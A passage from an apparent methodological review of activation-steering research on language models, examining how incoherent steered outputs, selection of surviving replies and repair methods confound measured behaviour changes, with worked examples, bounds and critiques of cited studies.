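Sprejer and colleagues take the bunching as a sign that steering mostly either succeeds completely or fails completely. But their distributions pool behaviours with very different starting points. Without steering, answers to exam questions averaged about 4.9 for professionalism and 1.0 for humour. Pooling those two behaviours would produce peaks at 1 and 5 even if steering did nothing. Separate distributions for each behaviour, or the change in each reply's score, would show whether the effect is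 all or nothing.

The averages for a single behaviour sometimes show whether the gain came from coherent or incoherent replies. For humour on the smaller model, average coherence under Auto Steer was 1.4, so at most 20 per cent of the replies can have scored 3 or more for coherence. Sprejer and colleagues report that steered behaviour scores for humour and similar traits were typically between 4 and 5. If humour averaged 4, the replies scoring below 3 for coherence must have averaged at least 3.75 for humour, even if every other reply scored 5. Most of the measured gain would then have come from text that was minimally coherent at best.

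Their accuracy figures also count replies without a properly marked answer as wrong. Accuracy on the smaller model fell from 64 to 46 per cent, and part of that drop may come from replies that never gave a usable answer. Across individual replies, coherence and accuracy had a correlation of about 0.30 in both models. Correlating coherence with the behaviour score, separately for each of the 14 behaviours, would give more direct evidence of whether loss of coherence raised that score.

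### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can have opposite effects on different prompts even where no text can degenerate. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed this on 40 sets of questions with two possible answers, using Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. For each question they measured

m = logit of the answer that shows the behaviour − logit of the other answer

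at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to m against strength and called its slope the steerability. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended.

The average slope was often positive, but individual questions varied widely. In several sets, nearly half the questions had a negative slope, so steering towards the behaviour made the model less likely to show it on those questions. Part of the variation came from the format. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled "A" and others when it was labelled "B", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels when computing the vectors.

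Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar pattern on 36 of these sets with Llama-2-7B-chat. Steering moved about a third of the questions the wrong way. The share ranged from 3 to 50 per cent between sets and was smaller where the differences between contrasting activations pointed in similar directions. They counted any fall in m, however slight, so many of these questions may have kept the same answer. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), develops the explanation that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly. It uses the same model and questions, so it is not independent confirmation.

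Later work still relies on the average. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the mean of m over all inputs. For a straight-line fit at fixed strengths, this slope equals the average of the slopes for individual inputs. A steerability of 1 can therefore mean that every input has a slope of 1, or that 60 per cent have a slope of 3 and 40 per cent a slope of −2.

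Effects on free text also vary between prompts. In the experiment by Qin and colleagues, steering at a strength of +4 raised Qwen's average score by 0.5 points on 12 questions that allow a personal answer, with no degenerate outputs. Seven scores did not change, four rose by one point and one rose by two, so no prompt's score changed by the average amount. The scale has only five steps, which can hide small shifts.

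### Dropping broken outputs selects the prompts

A coherence gate can remove the broken outputs from a mixed average, but the surviving prompts are not a random sample.

In another invented example, 30 of 100 unsteered replies show a behaviour. With steering, 60 of 100 replies stay coherent, and 30 of those show it. If the researcher scores the 40 broken replies as zero, the rate stays at 30 per cent and steering seems to have no effect. If the researcher drops them, steering seems to raise the rate from 30 to 50 per cent.

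Neither comparison gives the effect on the 60 prompts with coherent steered replies, because neither compares those replies with the unsteered replies to the same 60 prompts. If all 30 unsteered replies that showed the behaviour came from those 60 prompts, the rate among them was already 50 per cent and steering did not change it. If all 30 came from the 40 prompts whose replies became incoherent under steering, the rate among the 60 was zero and the effect is +50 points. The effect could be anywhere from 0 to +50 points until someone checks which prompts the 30 replies came from.

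*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of bias in a different setting, where researchers test a model's written reasoning only on problems it solved correctly. Applied to steering, let Y be 1 if the unsteered reply to a prompt shows the behaviour and 0 if not, and let C be 1 if the steered reply is coherent and 0 if not. Then

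(average of Y where C = 1) − (average of Y over all prompts) = Cov(Y, C) / P(C = 1)

The bias is zero if the prompts that survive are as likely as the others to have shown the behaviour. If all 30 prompts that showed the behaviour survive, the covariance is 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.60, or 0.12. Dividing by 0.60 gives 0.20, which is the whole apparent gain.

When researchers know something about why certain prompts survive, they can use a method from *Lost in the Funnel* (2026), a paper on ranking systems. The method splits the survivors' average into the original average, a change in the mix of groups, and a change within each group. Suppose half of 100 prompts describe a friendly opponent and half a hostile one. The unsteered model cooperates with 80 per cent of the friendly opponents and 20 per cent of the hostile ones, for an average of 50 per cent. An edit then breaks 10 friendly prompts and 40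 hostile ones but leaves the cooperation rate in each group unchanged. The model now cooperates in 34 of the 50 surviving cases, or 68 per cent, and the whole 18-point increase comes from the change in the mix.

Comparing prompts within the same group would remove that increase, but only where it comes from differences the researcher recorded. Even within the hostile group, the prompts that remain might be the ones on which the model was most likely to cooperate.

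This kind of selection already affects steering research. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examines steering on BBQ, a question-answering test for social bias that lets the model answer "unknown". Steering can change how often the model commits to an answer, and therefore which questions count towards its bias score. The paper measures part of this selection and also counts "unknown" answers to questions that contain enough information to be answered. Filtering by whether the model answered creates the same problem as filtering by whether its text was coherent.

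### Pairing replies by prompt

For the invented example, a researcher who had kept the unsteered replies could build a table like this one:

| | Steered reply shows the behaviour | Steered reply does not | Steered reply is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered reply shows the behaviour (30) | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Unsteered reply does not (70) | 15 | 27 | 28 |

Among the 60 surviving prompts, 18 replies (30 per cent) showed the behaviour without steering and 30 (50 per cent) showed it with steering, so the gain of 20 points is real for those prompts. Steering flipped 15 replies towards the behaviour and 3 away from it, and broke the same share of replies in both rows of the table. With different numbers in the cells, the same totals could have given an effect of zero.

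Unsteered replies are often available because most studies run the unsteered model for comparison. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used them to check how often steering made a model call a different tool from the one a request needed. For models with at least 4 billion parameters, steering succeeded in 56 to 78 per cent of all cases, and in 58 to 78 per cent of those in which the unsteered model had named the right tool. The success rate therefore hardly depended on requests that the model was already getting wrong.

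A judge model can also compare pairs of replies. *Therefore I am. I Think* gave its judges the user's query, the unsteered reply and the steered reply, and asked them to classify how the behaviour had changed. One category is for steered replies that reach a different final action through fluent, confident reasoning. This label records that the action flipped and the reasoning stayed coherent in the same output, which two separate averages cannot show.

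Medical statistics has a formal version of pairing for outcomes that exist only for some patients. Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, proposed grouping people by what would happen to them under each treatment, not by what happened under the one they received. Neither their work nor the related work in economics by Lee concerns language models, so applying it to steering is an extrapolation. It would sort prompts into four groups:

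- the reply is coherent with and without steering
- the reply is coherent only without steering
- the reply is coherent only with steering
- the reply is broken either way.

Only prompts with coherent replies in both conditions allow a comparison of behaviour. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments at once, so the patient's group usually remains unknown. But researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without steering, and under greedy decoding those two runs are enough to assign every prompt to its group.

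With sampling, a prompt may not fit clearly into one group, because it may get a coherent reply on one attempt and a broken one on the next. Researchers could generate several replies to each prompt in each condition and compare behaviour on the prompts where nearly all replies are coherent in both conditions. The result then applies only to the prompts most resistant to damage, which may not be the ones a reader cares about.

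### Bounds when the pairs are missing

If a paper publishes only totals, a reader can still calculate the smallest and largest effects that fit them. Lee (2009) did this for a job training programme in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*. Wages exist only for people with jobs, and training may change who has one. Lee assumed that training could affect employment in one direction only, then removed the highest or lowest wages from the group with the higher employment rate until the same share of each group remained.

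The corresponding assumption for steering is that an edit never repairs a reply that would otherwise be broken. In the example with 100 prompts, all unsteered replies are coherent, so this must hold. Removing 40 unsteered replies that showed the behaviour, or all of them if there are fewer than 40, gives the largest possible effect, again +50. Removing 40 that did not show it gives the smallest, again 0. The assumption is less safe when some unsteered replies are also broken, because a small edit might well stop a reply from looping.

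The range of possible effects narrows quickly when fewer steered replies are incoherent. If 90 steered replies stayed coherent and 45 of them showed the behaviour, the unsteered rate on those 90 prompts would be between 22 and 33 per cent, so the effect would be between +17 and +28 percentage points.

The range of possible changes can also be narrow when most replies become incoherent, if the rate before the stronger edit was close to zero or the maximum. In Cao and colleagues' sweep of Qwen3.5-27B, 40 of the 63 coherent replies at strength 3 were harmful, compared with one of 313 at strength 1. At most one of those 63 requests can have had a harmful reply at strength 1, so the stronger edit raised the harmful share on them by 62 to 63 points, which selection cannot explain.

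The Llama scores from Qin and colleagues allow a similar check at a strength of −4. The 40 unsteered answers averaged 4.525 out of 5, which is 19 points in total below the maximum. Even if all 19 missing points came from the 23 prompts whose answers stayed coherent under steering, those prompts would have averaged 4.17 before steering. With steering they averaged 3.00, a drop of 1.17 to 2.00 points. The drop is therefore real for those prompts, provided the judge rated the coherent answers correctly.

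Other results fail this check. When Alam switched off a different selection of heads in Llama, the unfairness rate dropped from 70.8 to 58.2 per cent, but 25 of the 80 replies were unclassifiable. The lower rate covers only the other 55 replies and corresponds to 32 unfair ones. Counting all 25 unclassifiable replies as unfair would give an overall rate of 71 per cent, and counting them all as fair would give 40 per cent. This range includes the original rate, so the totals don't establish any reduction in bias. Alam treats the drop as breakage and excludes it.

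The bounds are much wider for all prompts than for only those whose replies stayed coherent. At strength 3 in the Qwen3.5-27B sweep, the share of harmful replies could have been between 13 and 93 per cent if all 313 replies had stayed coherent. Pairing steered and unsteered replies to the same prompt does not narrow this range, because 250 prompts have no coherent steered reply to compare.

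## Experiments that repair the text and keep the edit

When steering makes a model's answers to some prompts incoherent, researchers can sometimes get coherent answers to those prompts by applying the edit differently. Reanalysing the original outputs cannot show how the model would have answered coherently. If the behaviour still changes once the text is coherent, the change does not depend on incoherence. If the change disappears, either the incoherence had produced it or the new method also weakened the steering.

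In the invented Prisoner's Dilemma, strong steering lowered the cooperation score by making replies unreadable, while cooperation was as common as before in the readable ones. Suppose a gentler method using the same direction lowers the score just as far but leaves every reply readable. This shows that the direction can reduce cooperation in readable text, but not that the original edit did so. Researchers therefore also need to compare the two methods' replies to the same prompts.

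### Rotating activations without changing their length

In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) tried to repair Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a plane. They argue that its collapses come partly from a formula that changes the activation's length and so disturbs later layers.

The formula they print does not change the length. Let p be the part of the activation h that lies in the plane. The older method replaces p with a vector of the same length at a chosen angle:

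h′ = (h − p) + |p| u

where u has length one and points along that angle. Because h − p is perpendicular to the plane, |h′|² = |h − p|² + |p|² = |h|². The two methods actually differ in what the angle means. The older formula points every token's in-plane part the same way, while the new one turns each part by the same amount from where it was, which preserves differences between tokens.

The new method also edits fewer layers, because it skips any layer where the average activations for the two contrasting sets of prompts have the same sign along the steering direction. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, any improvement must come from the relative rotation, the choice of layers or both.

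Dang and Ngo tested eight open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, at 10-degree steps around the full circle. Their method never raised perplexity above their limit of 2.0, while the older rotation and an adaptive version of it often did, especially in small models. Text that repeats in a loop can also have low perplexity, so the benchmark results are better evidence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Gemma-2-2B, with 100 questions per test.

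| Test | Unsteered | Older rotation | Adaptive rotation | Selective Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 71 | 0 | 38 | 71 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 70 | 0 | 8 | 69 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54 | 0 | 13 | 54 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55 | 1 | 14 | 56 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 38 | 0 | 27 | 40 |

With the older rotation, the model scored zero on the multiple-choice tests. Guessing would score higher, so the rotation must have left the model unable to give usable answers. Selective Steering kept the model's accuracy almost intact.

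The comparison provides much less evidence about what caused the change in behaviour. Dang and Ngo measured accuracy at the angle where each method had most changed refusal, according to one classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, the older rotation's best score on that classifier was zero, so every angle tied and this rule could not have selected the angle they report. A different classifier counted all 104 of the same method's outputs as successes. Because the score before the repair was either zero or 100%, depending on the classifier, it gives no baseline for judging how much of the change survived.

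### Keeping activations within a familiar range

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) varies the strength of the edit. At each token and edited layer, the method looks for the largest strength that keeps the activation within a range covering 95 per cent of activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour. The method checks only the main directions of variation, which account for 40 per cent of the total, so an activation can pass the check and still be unusual in other directions.

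They compared the method with two fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method, on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 judged whether each open-ended reply showed the behaviour. If A is the share of replies that showed it without steering and A′ the share with steering, the gain is

gain = (A′ − A) / (1 − A)

when the share rises. When it falls, they divide by A instead, which gives a negative number. The table averages the published results over the six models for two behaviours, hallucination and myopic reward, which means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

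| Method | Gain, hallucination | Perplexity | Gain, myopic reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.52 | 3.9 |
| MERA | 0.27 | 4.8 | 0.49 | 3.7 |
| Fixed strength, 1.5 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| Fixed strength, 1 | 0.06 | 4.2 | 0.05 | 3.6 |

Both adaptive methods changed behaviour much more than the fixed strengths did, with slightly higher perplexity. But no method here raised perplexity enough to suggest collapse, so there was no obvious damage to repair. MERA did about as well, even though it does not keep activations within a familiar range.

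The methods also steered with different strengths. For myopic reward on Gemma-2-2B, the average strength over layers and tokens was 0.33 for In-Distribution Steering, 0.28 for MERA and 0.08 for a nominal fixed strength of 1. The fixed method may have done badly simply because its total edit was smaller. In a third test, MERA did cause collapses, which Vogels and colleagues attribute to its larger average strength. If they are right, a weaker MERA edit might have prevented the collapses.

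Prompt activations may also be a poor guide to text the model is generating. In *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), a direction computed from prompts separated the training examples cleanly but did not predict which generated replies showed the behaviour.

### Editing only tokens past a decision boundary

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could restore honesty or compassion when a system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. They used Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, which are large models for steering research.

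The researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from good and bad replies. Its weights supplied a direction v of length one, and its boundary m determined which tokens to edit. With ρ as the activation's component along v, they compared three edits:

- The fixed edit adds the same vector at every token.
- The target edit adds (s − ρ)v where ρ is below m, which moves the component to a set value s.
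- The mirror edit adds 2α(m − ρ)v where ρ is below m, which reflects the activation across the boundary when α is 1 and pushes it further when α is larger.

A judge model scored the trait and the quality of the language (coherence) separately, from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the trait score, then the coherence score.

| | Bad prompt, unsteered | Fixed | Target | Mirror | Good prompt, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
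| Llama, honesty | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 | 93 / 95 |
| Llama, compassion | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 81 / 94 |
| Qwen, honesty | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 | 94 / 95 |
| Qwen, compassion | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 | 83 / 95 |

The closest result to a successful repair was for compassion in Llama, where the mirror edit scored 8 points higher for coherence than the fixed edit and kept 46 of the fixed edit's 53 points of added compassion. For honesty in Qwen, the mirror edit scored 26 points lower than the fixed edit at the same coherence. The fixed edit had not broken the text in that case, so the mirror edit was only a weaker edit.

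Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90 per cent of normal coherence, so these results provide little evidence about badly broken text. The damage is clearer in their ten-turn conversations about emotional distress. With the fixed edit on Llama, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 0.04 to 0.18 by the ninth turn, and coherence declined. With the mirror edit, repetition stayed stable. All three edits restored compassion, so the repetition was not necessary for higher compassion scores.

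The selective edits also moved activations much less. For compassion in Llama, the shift along the steering direction was orders of magnitude smaller than with the fixed edit, and for honesty it was about a third as large. Most of the fixed edit's shift for compassion therefore seems to have been unnecessary. A fixed edit at a lower strength might have worked as well, but Herbster and colleagues tried only whole-number strengths from 1 to 5.

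In a version of the game Among Us, two impostors lie to the other players, the crewmates. Steering the impostors towards honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49 to 95 per cent with the target edit and to 80 per cent with the mirror edit. The researchers attribute the increase to the impostors' honesty rather than to worse play, because neither edit measurably reduced the model's capabilities.

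Their own benchmarks contradict this for the target edit. With the same honesty vector, the target edit cut Llama's MMLU score from 82.2 to 65.8, more than the fixed edit did. The boundary was in the wrong place for ordinary questions, so the method edited many tokens that needed no correction. The mirror edit lowered the score by only about 3 points, so its 80 per cent is much better evidence. Some of the difference between 80 and 95 per cent could come from impostors who played badly.

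A boundary can also fail on replies to the prompts it was built for. *Sweep Less, Steer More* reports that in open-ended generation, a reply's behaviour did not track whether its activation fell on the positive or negative side of the steering direction. Herbster and colleagues found good separation in their own training data, even for single tokens, so the problem may depend on the behaviour.

### Leaving the stored prompt unedited

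Steering at every position also edits the prompt's entries in the key-value cache. Herbster and colleagues steered only the generated tokens, which leaves those entries intact. The table shows their results for the fixed edit, again with the trait first and coherence second.

| | All tokens | Generated tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 75 / 89 | 38 / 91 |
| Llama, compassion | 78 / 87 | 62 / 93 |
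| Qwen, honesty | 80 / 93 | 45 / 91 |
| Qwen, compassion | 71 / 95 | 60 / 93 |

For honesty in Llama, the gain over the unsteered model shrank from 51 points to 14, while coherence improved by only 2. There was very little broken text to remove, so we can't conclude that it had produced the missing 37 points. Herbster and colleagues suggest that editing the prompt's activations weakens the bad instructions stored there, and that part of the steering is lost when the prompt is left alone.

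This is only a partial test of keeping edits out of the cache, because the steered tokens still add edited entries of their own.

### Steering a random subset of tokens

In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered each token with probability p. They used sparse-autoencoder features to make the output of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B less toxic, more fearful or sadder. They chose the steering strength while steering every token and kept it fixed as they lowered p, so the experiment changes how often the edit occurs but not its nominal size.

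| p | Share of tokens steered, Gemma | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.287 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.706 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Both behavioural columns show changes in a classifier's assigned probability. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 kept 90 per cent of the reduction in toxicity but only 43 per cent of the gain in fear. In the toxicity test, perplexity and repetition rose steadily with p. The extra damage from denser steering therefore contributed little to the lower toxicity.

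Steering less often may have reduced fear by removing broken text that the classifier rated as fearful, or just by adding less of the fear direction. Eshraghi and colleagues give no fluency results for fear on Gemma that would help decide between these explanations. Sparse steering can also leave faulty text. In one of their examples from the fear task, with half the tokens steered, the continuation contained ungrammatical sentences about being ill with Covid, and the classifier gave it a fear probability of 0.98.

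The researchers haven't shown that skipping tokens helps, because they don't compare it with steering every token when both have the same behavioural effect. They describe frequency and strength as substitutes, and find that the best strength rises as p falls. Steering every token at a lower strength might therefore give the same behaviour and fluency as steering half of them at full strength.

Eshraghi and colleagues had already applied three other repairs in all these runs. They rescaled each activation to its original length, limited its component along the steering direction, and used a decoding rule that penalises repeated tokens. In a test on Gemma, the three together cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third.

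They state that the steering effect was the same with and without these repairs, but report no toxicity scores for this test. The steering cannot have been exactly the same, because restoring the original length usually shrinks the edit, and the limit on the component can shrink it further. The decoding penalty also lowers repetition whatever happens to the activations. Testing each repair separately, with a behavioural score, would show which one improved the text and how it affected the steering.

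### Steering away from degeneration itself

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) treated degeneration as a behaviour to steer. For an art installation, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct continued Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*, with its output fed back in as input. The story had to move between calm and storm along a set course. At each step the model wrote eight steered candidates, and a probe (a linear model trained on activations) picked the one closest to the target intensity.

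A judge model flagged 58 per cent of the resulting passages as degenerate, but it also flagged 50 per cent without steering. Its definition of degenerate covered loops and garbled words, but also stories that left the ship and passages in which the model spoke as an AI assistant.

The researchers then trained a second probe to recognise degenerate passages and computed steering vectors pointing from such passages towards Conrad's prose. To test the probe and the vectors, they gave the model 1,800 contexts, each containing ten passages, at least two of which were degenerate, and had it write the next passage.

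| Intervention | Change in share judged clean, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite flagged passages, up to eight attempts | +14.6 | 12.0 to 17.3 |
| The same, with steering on the retries | +13.7 | 10.9 to 16.4 |
| Steer every time, without the probe | +1.8 | −0.9 to 4.4 |

Rejecting flagged text helped, and steering the retries added no further benefit. Constant steering away from degeneration made no statistically detectable difference compared with doing nothing. In contexts dominated by a single kind of failure, rejection gained 19.0 points when the failure was assistant-like text but only 5.3 when it was incoherent language, the kind closest to what strong steering usually produces. The same judge had supplied the initial labels for the probe's training data, so part of the gain may reflect that judge's particular standards.

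A sweep over steering strengths shows why steering did not help. After strong edits in the middle layers, the probe no longer detected degeneration, but the judge found that these edits caused it. When the context was already degenerate, 83 per cent of continuations were clean without steering, 78 per cent at a relative strength of 0.05, and 10 per cent at 0.5. The edit moves activations directly towards the region the probe classifies as clean, so a coherence check on steered text needs to examine the text itself. Wei and colleagues chose gentle settings that stayed near the unsteered level, which left little room for a benefit.

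Rejection also showed that breakdown probably affected the main task. Discarding flagged candidates before choosing by intensity lowered the rank correlation between the story and its target course from 0.96 to 0.79. The average error for calm targets rose from 0.03–0.15 to 0.19–0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. For stronger winds, it changed by at most 0.08.

The filter removed about three of every eight candidates, and having fewer to choose from could explain some of the loss of accuracy. But that alone should affect steering towards storms as well as steering towards calm. Wei and colleagues found that the intensity probe could rate passages as calm when they had drifted away from the story. Some of the apparent success at steering towards calm had therefore come from text that no longer followed the instructions.

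### What a fair test would hold fixed

Researchers who propose a repair usually tune it themselves and choose what to compare it with. Herbster and colleagues tried seven strengths for each of their selective edits and five for the fixed edit. Vogels and colleagues set a key parameter of MERA on a dataset of spam text messages, then used it to steer hallucination and myopic reward. Such choices can make an older method look more fragile than it is. A fairer comparison would give every method the same number of trial settings, select the best setting for each on one set of prompts and report results on another.

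The model, direction, prompts, decoding rule and judges should also stay the same. The harder problem is that a repair often changes how much the edit moves the activations, even if the nominal strength stays the same. The simplest control is the original method at a lower strength, chosen to break as few replies as the repaired method does. In this invented example, all percentages are shares of the same 100 prompts:

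| Edit | Broken replies | Replies scored as showing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% |
| Original, full strength | 30% | 60% |
| Original, lower strength | 5% | 35% |
| Repaired | 5% | 55% |
| Repaired, random direction | 5% | 21% |

The repaired edit keeps 35 of the 40 points gained while breaking few replies, so the behaviour can change by that much in mostly coherent text. The original method gains only 15 points at the same level of damage, so the repair does more than weaken the edit. The random direction barely changes the score, so the repair alone does not explain the gain. If the repaired edit had scored 35 per cent instead of 55, reducing the strength of the original edit would have worked equally well.

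If the behaviour disappears after a repair, the researcher can strengthen the repaired edit until its average shift in activations along the steering direction matches the original edit's. If the text stays coherent and the behaviour still does not return, broken text becomes the more likely cause of the original change. If the text breaks again before the edit reaches that strength, the experiment cannot show whether the behaviour disappeared because the text was repaired or because the repair weakened the edit.
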